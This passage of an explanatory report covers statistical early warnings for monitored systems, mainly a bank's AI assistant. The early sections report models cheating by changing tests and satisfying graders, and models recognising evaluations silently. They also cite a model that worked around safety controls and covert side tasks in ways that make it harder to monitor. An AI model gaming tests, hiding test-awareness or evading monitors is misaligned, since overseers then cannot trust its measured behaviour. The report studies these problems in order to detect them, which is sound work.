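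These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was uncertain in some of the coding tests, and the results don't show that the released o3 behaves this way. The late version also often explained in its reasoning why it was breaking the promise, so a monitor could have flagged the breach.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in sensitivity to the grader could warn developers that training has begun to reward cheating. They tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until the models cheated by changing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. Nobody has yet shown that the method can detect cheating as it emerges.

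### Models that recognise a test

The flag rate in a safety test predicts behaviour in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test transcript had a 0.76 to 0.89 chance of getting a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they would think about it unprompted or change their behaviour because of it.

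Developers often track how frequently a model mentions that it is in a test. That number can fall while the ability to recognise tests grows. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which this happened. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but the rate at which the models identified tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Opus 4.6 may not have recognised all those tests at the time, because the question itself may have prompted it to think about them.

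To study silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer when it recognised a test, but not to discuss the test in its reasoning. On exam questions from the benchmark MMLU, the original model remarked in 34.5% of cases that it had a test question. The trained version did so in only 17.0%, but printed the symbol in 99.7%. The symbol also appeared in 14.8% of real conversations, so it is an imperfect label. Three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity failed to predict the symbol reliably.

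*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six models. Each had an internal signal that distinguished tests from real conversations, but the signal's correlation with what the model wrote about being tested never exceeded 0.19.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of being in a test, and that the model's misaligned responses sometimes became more common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's behaviour changes little when it states that it is being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Better test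 recognition therefore makes a low flag rate in tests less trustworthy, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse elsewhere.

One precaution is to compare tests with real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions testing in each, since a much higher rate in the tests would suggest that they look artificial. It cautions that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

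Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in real use, internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert side tasks, which the company calls "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". In the formula above, q may have fallen, so m could be higher than the flag rate suggests.

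### Bonuses for low injury rates

Organisations can learn to satisfy a monitor too, as a US criminal case shows. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, hired the Shaw Group to work at three nuclear sites and paid it bonuses tied to low injury rates. *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2013) reports that Shaw's safety manager, Walter Cardin, understated the number and severity of injuries between 2004 and 2006. The trial covered more than 80 injuries that Cardin had not properly recorded, including broken bones and torn ligaments.

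The false rates earned Shaw more than $2.5 million in bonuses. The company later paid back twice that amount, and a judge sentenced Cardin to 78 months in prison. Some workers testified that they had received proper medical treatment late or not at all. The US attorney said that the fraud also made employees more reluctant to report injuries and left safety problems unfixed. This single case doesn't show how common such fraud is.

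Reclassifying incidents to meet a target can make the recorded counts vary unusually little. Suppose a company averages six independent incidents a quarter and earns a bonus whenever it records five or fewer. If its safety manager reclassifies every incident after the fifth as too minor to count, the average falls only to 4.5, but the variance falls from 6 to 0.9. The dispersion index drops from 1 to 0.2, whereas it would have stayed at 1 if reports had gone missing at random because staff couldn't be bothered to file them.

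A target of zero incidents is harder to check because perfect safety and perfect concealment both produce a flat line at zero. The first person to report an incident also ends everyone's zero-incident record.

### Too steady to be chance

Low variance is usually ambiguous, but random sampling sets a floor below which an honest metric should rarely fall. Suppose the bank audits 1,000 independently chosen conversations a week, and each passes with probability 0.98. The standard deviation of the weekly pass rate should then be

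√(0.98 × 0.02/1000) = 0.00443, or 0.44 percentage points

In about two weeks out of three, between 16 and 24 conversations will fail. If the assistant's underlying failure rate also changes from week to week, the pass rate will vary more.

Now suppose that the pass rate over twelve weeks has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so that 19, 20 or 21 conversations fail in almost every week. The chi-squared statistic compares this spread with the expected one:

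χ² = (12 − 1) × 0.1²/0.443² = 0.56

On average it would be 11, its number of degrees of freedom (the number of weeks minus one, because the bank estimates the mean from the same data). A value of 0.56 or less would occur by chance about 2.5 times in a million. Even a standard deviation below 0.23 points would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, although an operator who checks hundreds of metrics should expect a few such results.

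The test can reveal figures that were invented or nudged towards a target, but not failures that go missing at random. If the bank's auditors overlook half of all failures, the pass rate rises to 99% and its standard deviation falls to 0.31 points, which is the floor for a 99% pass rate. A model that has learned to avoid a monitor's flags could pass the test in the same way.

### Fisher and Mendel's peas

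The best-known use of this reasoning is the statistician R. A. Fisher's check of the data that founded genetics. Gregor Mendel reported in 1865 that when hybrid pea plants fertilised themselves, about three quarters of the offspring showed one version of a trait, such as round seeds, and one quarter showed the other. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, Fisher (1936) tested whether Mendel's counts varied as much as expected by chance.

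Mendel's results looked normal individually, but they were repeatedly close to his theory. In one experiment, for example, 1,850 of 7,324 seeds were wrinkled, which is 19 more than a quarter, and chance would typically produce a deviation of about 37. But in one group of experiments, χ² was 3.7 against an expected 15. For the data that Fisher dated to 1863, a fit as close as Mendel's would hardly occur once in 2,000 trials. For all the experiments together, Franklin (2019) gives Fisher's probability as 7 in 100,000, while Piegorsch, in *The Questions Of Fit In The Gregor Mendel Controversy*, gives about 3 in 100,000.

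Fisher also found that some of Mendel's results agreed with a prediction that was slightly wrong. Mendel wanted to know which plants with the common version of a trait were hybrids that could pass on the other version. He grew ten offspring from each plant and classified it as a hybrid if any of them showed the other version. In theory, a third of such plants are pure, or 200 of the 600 he tested. But there is a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) that all ten offspring of a hybrid will show the common version, so some hybrids will look pure. Mendel should therefore have counted about 223 pure plants, but he reported 201.

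Fisher calculated that chance would produce a deviation this convenient once in 29 trials. A later experiment showed a similar deviation, and chance would produce both only once in 444 trials. An operator can make the same comparison if independent evidence implies that a metric's target is slightly wrong. Honestly reported values should match what the evidence implies, whereas invented values are likely to stay at the target.

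Fisher argued that invented data fit too well because most people underestimate how often chance produces large deviations. He suspected that an assistant "who knew too well what was expected" had deceived Mendel. He also considered whether whoever sorted deformed or discoloured seeds had unconsciously favoured the theory, but this could not explain the results for whole plants. Most of that discrepancy would disappear if Mendel grew fifteen offspring per plant instead of ten in the later experiment. Scholars still argue about the data, and many reject the charge of fraud.

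### Innocent reasons for a steady metric

The floor of 0.44 points assumes that every audit is a fresh, independent draw. If the bank audits the same items every week, or items with the same mix of difficulty, the variance of the pass rate is

[p(1 − p) − v]/n

where p is the average pass probability, v is the variance of that probability between items, and n is the number of items. A test set can therefore be very steady if some items almost always pass and others almost always fail.

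- **Repeated items:** Suppose the bank asks the same 1,000 questions every week. The assistant always passes 978, always fails 18, and passes the other four half the time. The average pass rate is 98% and its standard deviation is 0.1 points, exactly the pattern that looked like fraud.
- **Stratified items:** Suppose the bank always audits 960 easy conversations, which never fail, and 40 about mortgages, of which half fail on average. The standard deviation is 0.32 points instead of 0.44, because the number of hard conversations no longer varies by chance.
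- **More data per reading:** The floor is also lower if each reading is a four-week average, or comes from 20,000 automated checks instead of 1,000 audits.

The individual audit records can help show whether one of these explanations applies or someone invented the figures. In the first example, the same 18 questions should fail every week. If the bank draws new conversations at random each week and 19 to 21 still fail almost every time, it should find out who records the results and what depends on them.

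## Tests that separate improvement from fragility and concealment

Individual audit records can expose invented figures, but most of the mechanisms that lower variance leave genuine records. To tell these mechanisms apart, an operator has to measure more than the variance. The table shows how each mechanism should affect five measurements. Under-reporting here means reports go missing at random, and concealment means someone or something keeps particular problems from the monitor. The entries follow from the models and experiments described above, and nobody appears to have checked the whole table on a deployed AI service.

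| Mechanism | Variance | AC1 | Recovery after a shock | Control effort | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker shocks | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls | Fewer errors in bad weeks |
| Faster recovery | Falls | Falls | Faster at every size | Varies | Errors end sooner |
| Growth in volume | Falls for rates | Rises towards its true value | Unchanged | Grows with volume | Same error rate |
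| Shrinking sensitivity | Falls | Rises | Slower | Varies | Errors last longer |
| Narrowing basin | Falls | Falls | Faster after small shocks, none after large ones | Varies | Normal until the escape |
| Heavier control | Steady or falls | Steady or falls | Fast up to the control's limit | Rises | More errors before correction |
| Correlated failure | Falls at each service | Varies | Slow when many services fail together | Varies | Same errors at several services |
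| Under-reporting | Falls | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Smaller share of errors reported |
| Concealment | Falls, sometimes below the sampling floor | Varies | Unchanged | Varies | Surprise audits find more than announced ones |

A rise in lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) suggests that volume is growing or sensitivity is shrinking, and subtracting the sampling variance distinguishes the two. A fall in AC1 has more possible causes, including under-reporting, which an audit can detect, and heavier control, which a record of control effort can reveal.

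Faster recovery and a narrowing basin are harder to tell apart because they look alike in passive data, which the operator collects without disturbing the system. Titus and colleagues conclude that nobody can confidently infer risk from variance and AC1 without knowing how the landscape can change. Shocks of different sizes can provide some of that knowledge.

### Shocks of different sizes

The narrower and the deeper valley described earlier had the same recovery rate (λ = 2 per week), variance and AC1, but very different escape times. Their ridges were 2.7 and 3.9 units from the floor. For the simplest valley shape that matches those figures, a deviation x towards a ridge at distance d shrinks at the rate λx(1 − x/d), so

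time to halve = (1/λ) ln[(2d − x)/(d − x)]

The next table gives this time for four sizes of shock, ignoring random noise.

| Size of shock | Narrower valley | Deeper valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 days | 2.7 days |
| 1.5 | 4.1 days | 3.4 days |
| 2.5 | 9 days | 4.7 days |
| 3.0 | Never | 5.9 days |

A small shock cannot distinguish the two valleys, and the largest pushes the system in the narrower valley over the ridge. Intermediate shocks are useful because that system recovers noticeably more slowly but still recovers. An operator can therefore start with a small shock, increase its size gradually, and stop when recovery slows out of proportion to the shock. Each size needs several repeats because ordinary fluctuations in both valleys have a standard deviation of 0.5.

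An experiment with yeast shows how much passive observation can miss. In *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation*, Axelrod, Sanchez and Gore (2015) used cells with an artificial genetic switch that made them glow green or red. The concentration of one chemical set how close the green state was to its tipping point. Without a shock, only about 0.5% of green cells turned red at any of the concentrations compared, so the cells looked equally stable at all of them. The team then changed the concentration of a second chemical for a day, returned it to its original level and waited another day. The great majority of cells close to the tipping point switched, while almost none far from it did. A stronger shock switched more cells than a weak one.

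Heat, salt, alcohol and a pulse of glucose gave the same result, although three of these have no obvious connection to the switch. But none of the four revealed a loss of resilience in cells that started red. Heat, salt and alcohol made those cells produce more of the red protein, which pushed them away from the ridge. A shock test can therefore give false reassurance if it pushes in the wrong direction. If the bank fears that a surge of difficult questions will overload its reviewers, a test with a surge of easy ones may not reveal that weakness.

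### Reading a time series step by step

Many operators will begin with the data they already have. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, set out a procedure that is now standard:

1. **Prepare the series.** Use readings from before the suspected change, at equal intervals and without gaps. The interval must be shorter than the system's recovery time.
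2. **Remove the trend.** Subtract a smooth curve, but not one so flexible that it also removes the slow swings of interest.
3. **Slide a window.** Calculate AC1 and the variance within a window, often half the length of the series. Move the window along by one reading and repeat.
4. **Measure the trend in the results.** For Kendall's τ, count the pairs of windows in which the later value is higher, subtract the pairs in which it is lower, and divide by the number of pairs.
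5. **Vary the choices.** Repeat the analysis with other window lengths and degrees of smoothing.
6. **Compare with chance.** Fit a model with constant resilience to the detrended data, simulate 1,000 series from it, and count how many show an equally strong trend.

Dakos and colleagues tried this on a simulated pasture that collapsed after about 970 readings. The τ for AC1 was 0.94, and at most one simulated series in 1,000 matched it. About 7% of the simulated series matched the τ for the standard deviation. The rise in standard deviation would therefore have failed the usual 5% test, even though the record was long and the collapse was certain.

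The last step matters because overlapping windows produce trends by themselves. Suppose the bank has 104 weekly readings and uses a 52-week window, which gives 53 values of AC1. If these were independent, chance would produce a τ beyond ±0.19 only about 5% of the time. But neighbouring windows share 51 of their 52 weeks, so much larger values are common. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, found that a τ at the 90th percentile when each window covered 5% of the series was only at about the 60th when each window covered half of it. They recommend a modified Mann–Kendall test, which allows for the correlation between windows and needs no simulated series.

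An analyst investigating a fall in variance also has to test for trends in both directions. The usual one-sided test detects only a rise. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) advises against that test when the direction is unknown, because a narrowing basin lowers both indicators. It also warns that a new measuring instrument can create a false trend. At the bank, a new program for classifying complaints would be such an instrument.

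Outliers tend to make a system look more resilient than it is, as Liu, Morr and colleagues (2026) show in *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators*. In a year of weekly readings with a true AC1 of 0.78, a single faulty reading five standard deviations from the mean would lower the estimate to about 0.5, making recovery look almost three times as fast as it is.

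Some analysts estimate λ from AC1 and again from the variance, and treat agreement between the two estimates as confirmation. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimates are not independent. In a series without gaps, their agreement depends mostly on the size of the first reading, and they can agree even for a series of random numbers.

For a system with a controller, van Beers and colleagues recommend applying the analysis to the controller's output. At the bank, that would be the reviewers' queue or the number of retries.

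### How many readings are enough?

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give a minimum of 30 to 50 readings per window, which is enough to calculate AC1 but often too few to detect a change in it. Chen and colleagues simulated 400 pastures under slowly increasing grazing pressure and reduced each record to fewer readings. τ tended to be positive, as it should be, with 2,000 readings, but was positive and negative about equally often with 200 or fewer. The test was hard because grazing rose only from 0.6 to 1.1 and the collapse point was 2.6. A system much closer to its threshold would give a clearer signal but leave the operator less time to respond.

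More frequent readings help only up to a point. In the linear model, even a continuous record of length T leaves a relative error in λ of about

√(2/(λT))

where λT is the length of the record in recovery times. An error of 20% requires 50 recovery times. If a complaint rate takes four weeks to recover, that is almost four years, whether the bank records it weekly or every minute. Infrequent readings can still make matters worse. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, a study of currency markets, found that a real signal can fail a significance test if the readings are too sparse or the warning period is too short.

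Few AI services stay the same for 50 recovery times. At the pace of major releases described earlier, only six or seven recovery times fit between releases for a complaint rate with a four-week recovery time, which leaves an error of about 55%. Updates every few weeks would leave almost no usable record. An analyst who combines records from several versions would be measuring differences between versions as well as any slow loss of resilience.

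The bank could avoid this problem by choosing a metric that recovers faster. If the backlog in its review queue has a recovery time of four hours, 50 recovery times take just over eight days, which could fit between two updates. The bank could then compare a short, dense record from one version with a similar record from the next. Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring resilience in bursts*, tested this kind of comparison on a simulated pasture and on a patient who recorded his moods up to ten times a day while reducing his antidepressants. The patient's full record contained 829 readings before he relapsed into depression, but two bursts totalling 120 readings were enough to detect the rise in variance.

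Delecroix and colleagues knew when the relapse had happened and timed the bursts of readings accordingly, which an operator can't do. With a fixed number of readings, more bursts give an earlier warning but make each burst less reliable. Using bursts between software updates is an inference from this work. It would show whether recovery had changed, but not whether the update caused the change.

### Comparing many units at once

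When conditions change quickly, comparing many similar units at the same moment can work better than following one unit over time. Units spread further apart when each recovers more slowly from its own shocks, and a single snapshot can show this without a sliding window.

Clarke and colleagues compared variance across places with indicators over time, using a ring of connected places all approaching the same tipping point. When the places did not influence one another, variance across them still gave some warning when the system responded only about as fast as its conditions changed. Indicators over time gave warning only when the system responded about ten times faster than that. Variance across places also raised fewer false alarms when the ring was moving away from its tipping point.

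The method fails when coupling is strong, because neighbouring places even out their differences. In Clarke and colleagues' equations, a pattern with k waves around the ring fades at the rate λ + Dk², where D is the strength of the coupling, and its variance is proportional to 1/(λ + Dk²). Suppose λ falls from 2.00 to 0.44, as it did on the approach to the tipping point in the report's first table. Without coupling, the variance across places grows 4.5-fold. With D = 80, where correlations extend over the whole ring, the variance of the longest wave (k = 1) grows by only 2%. The average of all places still recovers at the rate λ, so it slows as much as it would without coupling. But there is only one average, so the analyst has to go back to tracking it over time.

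Neither method works in these simulations when conditions change quickly and coupling is strong, and many AI services may be in this position. A bank can compare the complaint rates of 200 branches, but they all use the same assistant, so they are effectively one unit when the fault is in the assistant itself. The comparison is more promising for parts that recover separately, such as review teams with their own queues or groups of AI agents with their own records. The bank should also subtract each branch's normal complaint rate before comparing branches, because some, such as those with many mortgage customers, will always get more complaints.

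### Running a controlled shock

Measuring recovery directly avoids many of these statistical problems. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes a falling recovery rate after small, controlled disturbances as the most direct sign that a tipping point is near.

Engineers can produce such disturbances in software through fault injection, which means deliberately creating faults such as a slow database or a missing document. The bank could withhold its fee table from the assistant for ten minutes, or add a known number of old questions to the queue. It would measure how long the error rate or the backlog took to halve, then repeat the test with larger faults. The faults have to get past the first layer of control. In the agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, automatic retries absorbed most of the injected faults before they reached the agent, so the tests revealed little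 about the agent.

Tests should also include demanding work, as drone simulations by van Beers and colleagues showed. A drone could still hover after one rotor had lost 90% of its thrust, but it went out of control on every figure-of-eight flight after a loss of 80%.

A staged release gives a new version to a small group of customers first. If the bank chooses the group at random, both versions face the same holidays and news stories, so a difference in recovery is unlikely to come from different shocks. Ecologists used a similar design in *Time scale of resilience loss*. They fertilised one lake to cause an algal bloom, left a second alone, and compared the AC1 of their algae measurements. The difference between the lakes rose sharply as the bloom approached, and the team stopped fertilising when the warning appeared.

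The bank could set a stopping rule in the same way and withdraw the new version if recovery becomes too slow. But a release to 5% of customers can't show what happens at full load. If both versions share reviewers, a bad new version will also slow the old one's recovery and hide part of the difference.

The deliberate errors in a shock test can hurt real customers, so the bank should first run the test on a copy of the service with replayed conversations. A live test needs approval beforehand, a small group, a fault engineers can undo at once, and someone with the authority to stop it. Some cases are unsuitable for any live test, such as payments the bank can't reverse or conversations with people in distress. The most informative shocks push the service close to the ridge, so the bank should run the largest ones only on the copy.

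### Seeded problems for the monitor

A seeded test can also measure how well the monitor works, because the operator inserts known problems and counts how many the monitor catches. In an earlier example, a bank's flag rate fell either because the model misbehaved less or because the monitor's chance of catching each case had dropped from 0.8 to 0.16. If the bank inserts 50 known cases, the monitor should flag about 40 of them in the first situation and 8 in the second. Chance would rarely move either number by more than six, so a single afternoon's test could show which explanation is right.

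The result applies to real problems only if the seeded ones resemble them. A monitor may catch an obvious textbook error and miss a subtle one, and many models can tell a test from real use. The bank can reduce both risks by basing the seeded problems on past incidents and varying them in each test. It should also keep them out of the training data, since a monitor that has learned to recognise them would score well even if it caught nothing else.

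To treat human reviewers fairly, the bank should tell them that it sometimes inserts errors, though not when. If they miss one, the bank should remove it before it reaches a customer. Punishing individual reviewers for their scores would give them a reason to warn one another about the inserted errors, and the test would become one more metric that people learn to satisfy. The bank also has to keep inserted errors out of the official incident count.

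### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

A seeded test measures how well a monitor catches known kinds of problem. The bank can use capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals, to estimate how many real incidents went unreported. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

For the bank, audits are one catch and complaints the other. Suppose that in one quarter audits find 40 incidents, complaints reveal 30, and 6 appear in both lists. Complaints therefore caught 6 of the 40 audited incidents, or 15%. If they caught the same share of all incidents, the total is

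40 × 30/6 = 200

In the next quarter, audits find 40 incidents again, but complaints identify only 15, and 3 are in both lists. Complaints have halved, but the estimated number of incidents is still 40 × 15/3 = 200. The reporting probability has fallen from 15% to 7.5%.

These estimates are rough because there are so few matches. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives 181 and 163, with standard errors of 51 and 60. The bank therefore has no evidence that incidents fell, but it can't rule out that they fell by half. To reduce the error to about 10% at the first quarter's rates, it would need nearly 70 matches, which would take almost three years at six a quarter, or less time with a larger audit.

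The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an incident in the audit list is as likely as any other to be in the complaint list. It also assumes that staff match the records correctly and that both lists draw from the same set of incidents.

Independence fails if some incidents are easy for everyone to notice. Suppose that 50 of 200 incidents are conspicuous, and that audits find 25 of these and complaints report 20. Of the other 150, audits find 15 and complaints report 10. The lists still contain 40 and 30 incidents, but they should now have 11 in common, so the estimate drops to 109. If auditors skip conversations that already have a complaint, the lists have too few matches and the estimate is too high.

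Auditing randomly chosen conversations removes much of this bias if the auditors recognise subtle incidents as well as obvious ones. It doesn't help with incidents that can't appear on either list, such as a mistake that both the customer and the auditor accept as correct.

### The bank's assistant goes through the tests

The bank's analysts can now apply these tests to the complaint rate, which has been steady for six months. The numbers in this example are invented.

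The analysts start with the simplest explanation, growth in volume. It can't explain the change, because the assistant handled about 40,000 conversations a week in both periods. At that volume, sampling noise alone should give the complaint rate a standard deviation of 0.054 points. The actual standard deviation was 0.18 points in the first year and is now 0.05. The current value is close to the level expected from sampling noise, so there is no sign that anyone invented the figures. But because almost all the remaining variation is sampling noise, the AC1 of the complaint rate can't show how fast the service recovers.

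Next they look for missing complaints, because a redesign had moved the complaint button. Auditors read 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from each period, with the dates hidden. They find 200 problems in the earlier set, of which 60 led to a complaint, and 196 in the later set, of which 59 did. The reporting probability has stayed at 30%. If it had halved, only about 30 of the later problems would have led to a complaint. The audit is also evidence against concealment, since the bank's staff could not have known which conversations the auditors would read.

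The first hint of trouble is in the record of control effort. Reviewers still correct about 600 drafts a week, but the bank has replaced twelve reviewers with four who have better tools, so each now makes about 150 corrections a week instead of 50.

The analysts then examine the review queue, which has hourly records. They compare 200 hours before the change with 200 hours after it, with the daily cycle removed. AC1 has fallen from 0.78 to 0.61, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors, so the recovery time has probably dropped from four hours to two. The variance of the backlog has halved, as the linear model predicts if recovery is twice as fast and the shocks are the same. These results rule out shrinking sensitivity as the main cause and make weaker shocks unlikely. The remaining explanations are a real improvement and a narrowing basin.

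To tell these apart, the bank adds copies of old, difficult drafts to the queue and measures how long the extra backlog takes to halve. Reviewers' comments on the copies are never sent to customers, and extra staff stand by to handle the real drafts. The analysts compare the results with real surges of similar size from the previous year.

| Extra drafts | Time to halve, twelve reviewers | Time to halve, four reviewers |
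|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 100 | 3.2 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 200 | 3.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 300 | 4.4 hours | Backlog still growing when the test stopped |

The four reviewers recover faster from small surges, but no faster from a surge of 200 drafts, and they can't recover from one of 300. A test with deliberately inserted errors suggests why. The reviewers caught 46 of 50 on an ordinary day but only 33 during the surge of 200 drafts. In normal operation, missed errors come back as new questions and corrections, which add to the queue and create the feedback that a second stable state requires.

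So the steadier complaint rate reflects a real improvement in ordinary weeks, but the bank can now recover from a smaller range of disruptions. It can keep the new tools and put several former reviewers on call for surges, then repeat the test with 300 drafts to see whether the backlog clears. It should run the test again after each major update, because a new model may produce different errors. The bank would need figures from its supplier to find out whether other banks' assistants would fail in the same week.

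## How reliable these warnings have been

Every test in the bank's example had a clear result, which is rare with real data. Ecologists have looked for early-warning signals in lakes, plankton and beehives for more than a decade, nearly always the classic ones of rising variance and lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1). Their results range from clear success to performance no better than guessing. There seems to be no comparable record for falling variance, so these results are relevant to it only through the theory behind both signals.

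### A lake experiment that worked

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known success. At first, small plankton-eating fish dominated the team's lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass. The team added 42 more over two summers. The bass bred, ate many of the small fish and drove others into hiding. By August 2010 the food web resembled that of a nearby lake full of bass, left alone for comparison.

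Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes. In July 2009, more than a year before the change was complete, the recovery rate of the daily readings fell close to zero and AC1 approached 1. Variance was high for most of that summer. An earlier model of the lake had predicted such signals, so the team did not select them after seeing the data.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they had created ideal conditions. They changed the lake slowly, measured it often, and could compare it with a second lake that had the same weather. The signals also appeared after the food web had begun to change, and they did not test whether anyone could still have reversed the change.

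### Thousands of drawings on Reddit

Measuring how often the signals fail requires many transitions in similar systems, not just one lake. Reddit's online game r/place provided them. In 2022, 10.4 million users coloured pixels on a shared canvas over three and a half days. Communities drew pictures, defended them and overwrote those of their rivals. In *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025) counted a transition when more than 35% of a picture suddenly differed from its usual appearance.

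Researchers trained a machine-learning system on the histories of thousands of pictures, including variance, autocorrelation, the number of active users and the complexity of the image. It detected half of the transitions due within 20 minutes and wrongly flagged 3.7% of other moments. It did only slightly worse on the 2023 game, which was not in its training data. But the system checks every picture every five minutes, so with a 3.7% false-alarm rate, a picture in no danger would spend about 53 minutes a day under a false warning.

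Variance was the best of the standard indicators but did far worse than the trained system. Even the trained system did no better than guessing on 27% of transitions. The pictures tended to show strong slowing down shortly before a transition and mild speeding up earlier, when defenders were restoring pixels quickly. The earlier speeding up is the closest thing to critical speeding up in the field record, although the defenders may simply have been responding to attacks.

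An early version of the system learned to treat stability as a warning sign. Falmagne and colleagues traced this to their definition of a transition, which only counted changes that began from a stable picture. They fixed this by using only stable moments, whether or not a transition followed. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI services, because an analyst who defines an outage as a sudden departure from a steady baseline will always find a steady baseline before outages.

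### Weak results on lakes, plankton and bees

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes consider shallow lakes the ecosystem for which theory most strongly predicts slowing down. But the signals did poorly when O'Brien, Deb and colleagues tested them on plankton records from nine lakes (*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, 2023). The team compared 44 time series from before a critical transition with 242 others, and chose the data processing that worked best on the 44.

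With yearly data, the usual sliding-window method classified only 29% of series correctly. The best approach, which combined data from several species, reached 71%, but its margin of error included 50%. A neural network called EWSNet recognised 92% of the monthly series that led to a transition, but correctly ruled out a transition in only 20% of the others. Rescaling the data changed these figures to 12% and 77%.

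Part of the explanation is that few lakes changed in the way the theory describes. O'Brien and colleagues examined plant and animal plankton separately in each lake and found a critical transition in only four of the 18 cases. Other abrupt changes probably had different causes, such as a sudden change in conditions. This is a reason not to reject the theory, but it doesn't help a lake manager, who can't know in advance which kind of change is coming.

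An earlier test by Burthe and colleagues covered 126 records of marine and freshwater species. According to *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, 9% of the outcomes for variance were correct warnings, 53% were false alarms and 38% were missed changes. Only about one in seven variance alarms was right, compared with about one in five for autocorrelation.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest failure, based on temperature records from ten Italian honey bee hives. Parasitic mites infested five colonies, which eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five nearly free of mites. The table shows the chance that an indicator ranks a colony that collapsed above one that survived, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

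| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising AC1 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With only five hives in each group, the standard error expected by chance is about 0.19, so none of these figures differs reliably from 0.5. Variance and AC1 often rose in the infested hives, as theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. Proverbio and colleagues conclude that a signal can exist without being a useful predictor.

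In their simulations, the signals took about four years to become statistically significant even under ideal conditions, whereas mites can destroy a colony in one or two. Temperature may also be the wrong metric. Bees work to keep the hive near 35 °C in summer, and in several hives the temperature stayed stable while the colony shrank. Hive temperature corresponds to the controlled output of an AI service, and the bees' effort to control it might have been more informative.

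### Why warnings look better in hindsight

Researchers often test warning signals on past collapses because those are the cases they have data for. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that this can create evidence for a warning that never existed. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance that an innocent person matches the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. In a 1968 California case, a prosecutor argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of fitting the culprit's description, but in a city of millions, several innocent people might still fit it.

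Boettiger and Hastings simulated an ecological population under constant conditions. The population had a second stable state, extinction, but was not approaching a tipping point. They selected 266 runs in which the population had died out purely by chance and analysed the data from just before each collapse. Variance and lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) tended to rise more strongly in these runs than in the others.

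A population can cross the ridge by chance only through a quick series of steps in the same direction. Those steps take it far from its normal state, which raises variance, and each resembles the last, which raises lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1). These increases would have been of little use as a forecast, because a population partway up the slope is still more likely to fall back than to cross.

This criticism applies to the ancient climate records described earlier, which researchers chose because the climate had shifted. It also applies to any review of an AI company's charts from the weeks before its worst outages. To avoid the bias, the company should also examine randomly chosen weeks that no outage followed. Experimenters avoid it by choosing their subjects beforehand, as the drone team did when it cut the propellers itself.

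### Slowing down without a tipping point

A genuine slowdown does not always end in collapse. *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues, 2013) used the same overgrazing model as Dakos but varied K, the amount of vegetation the land can carry. When K is 2 instead of 10, the vegetation declines smoothly as grazing increases, without collapsing, but variance and AC1 still rise.

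With K = 2, the model has no tipping point, yet its recovery rate λ falls from 1 without grazing to 0.5 at a grazing pressure of 1, and then increases again. If random shocks to the vegetation have constant strength, variance doubles as λ falls and then drops back as λ increases.

Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, go further and show that the signals can appear even when the recovery rates of a system's parts do not change. This happens when one part strongly affects another but receives little influence in return. For a simple example, let y be the number of faults in the bank's documents and x the complaint rate, both measured as deviations from normal:

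dy = −y dt + σ dW₁

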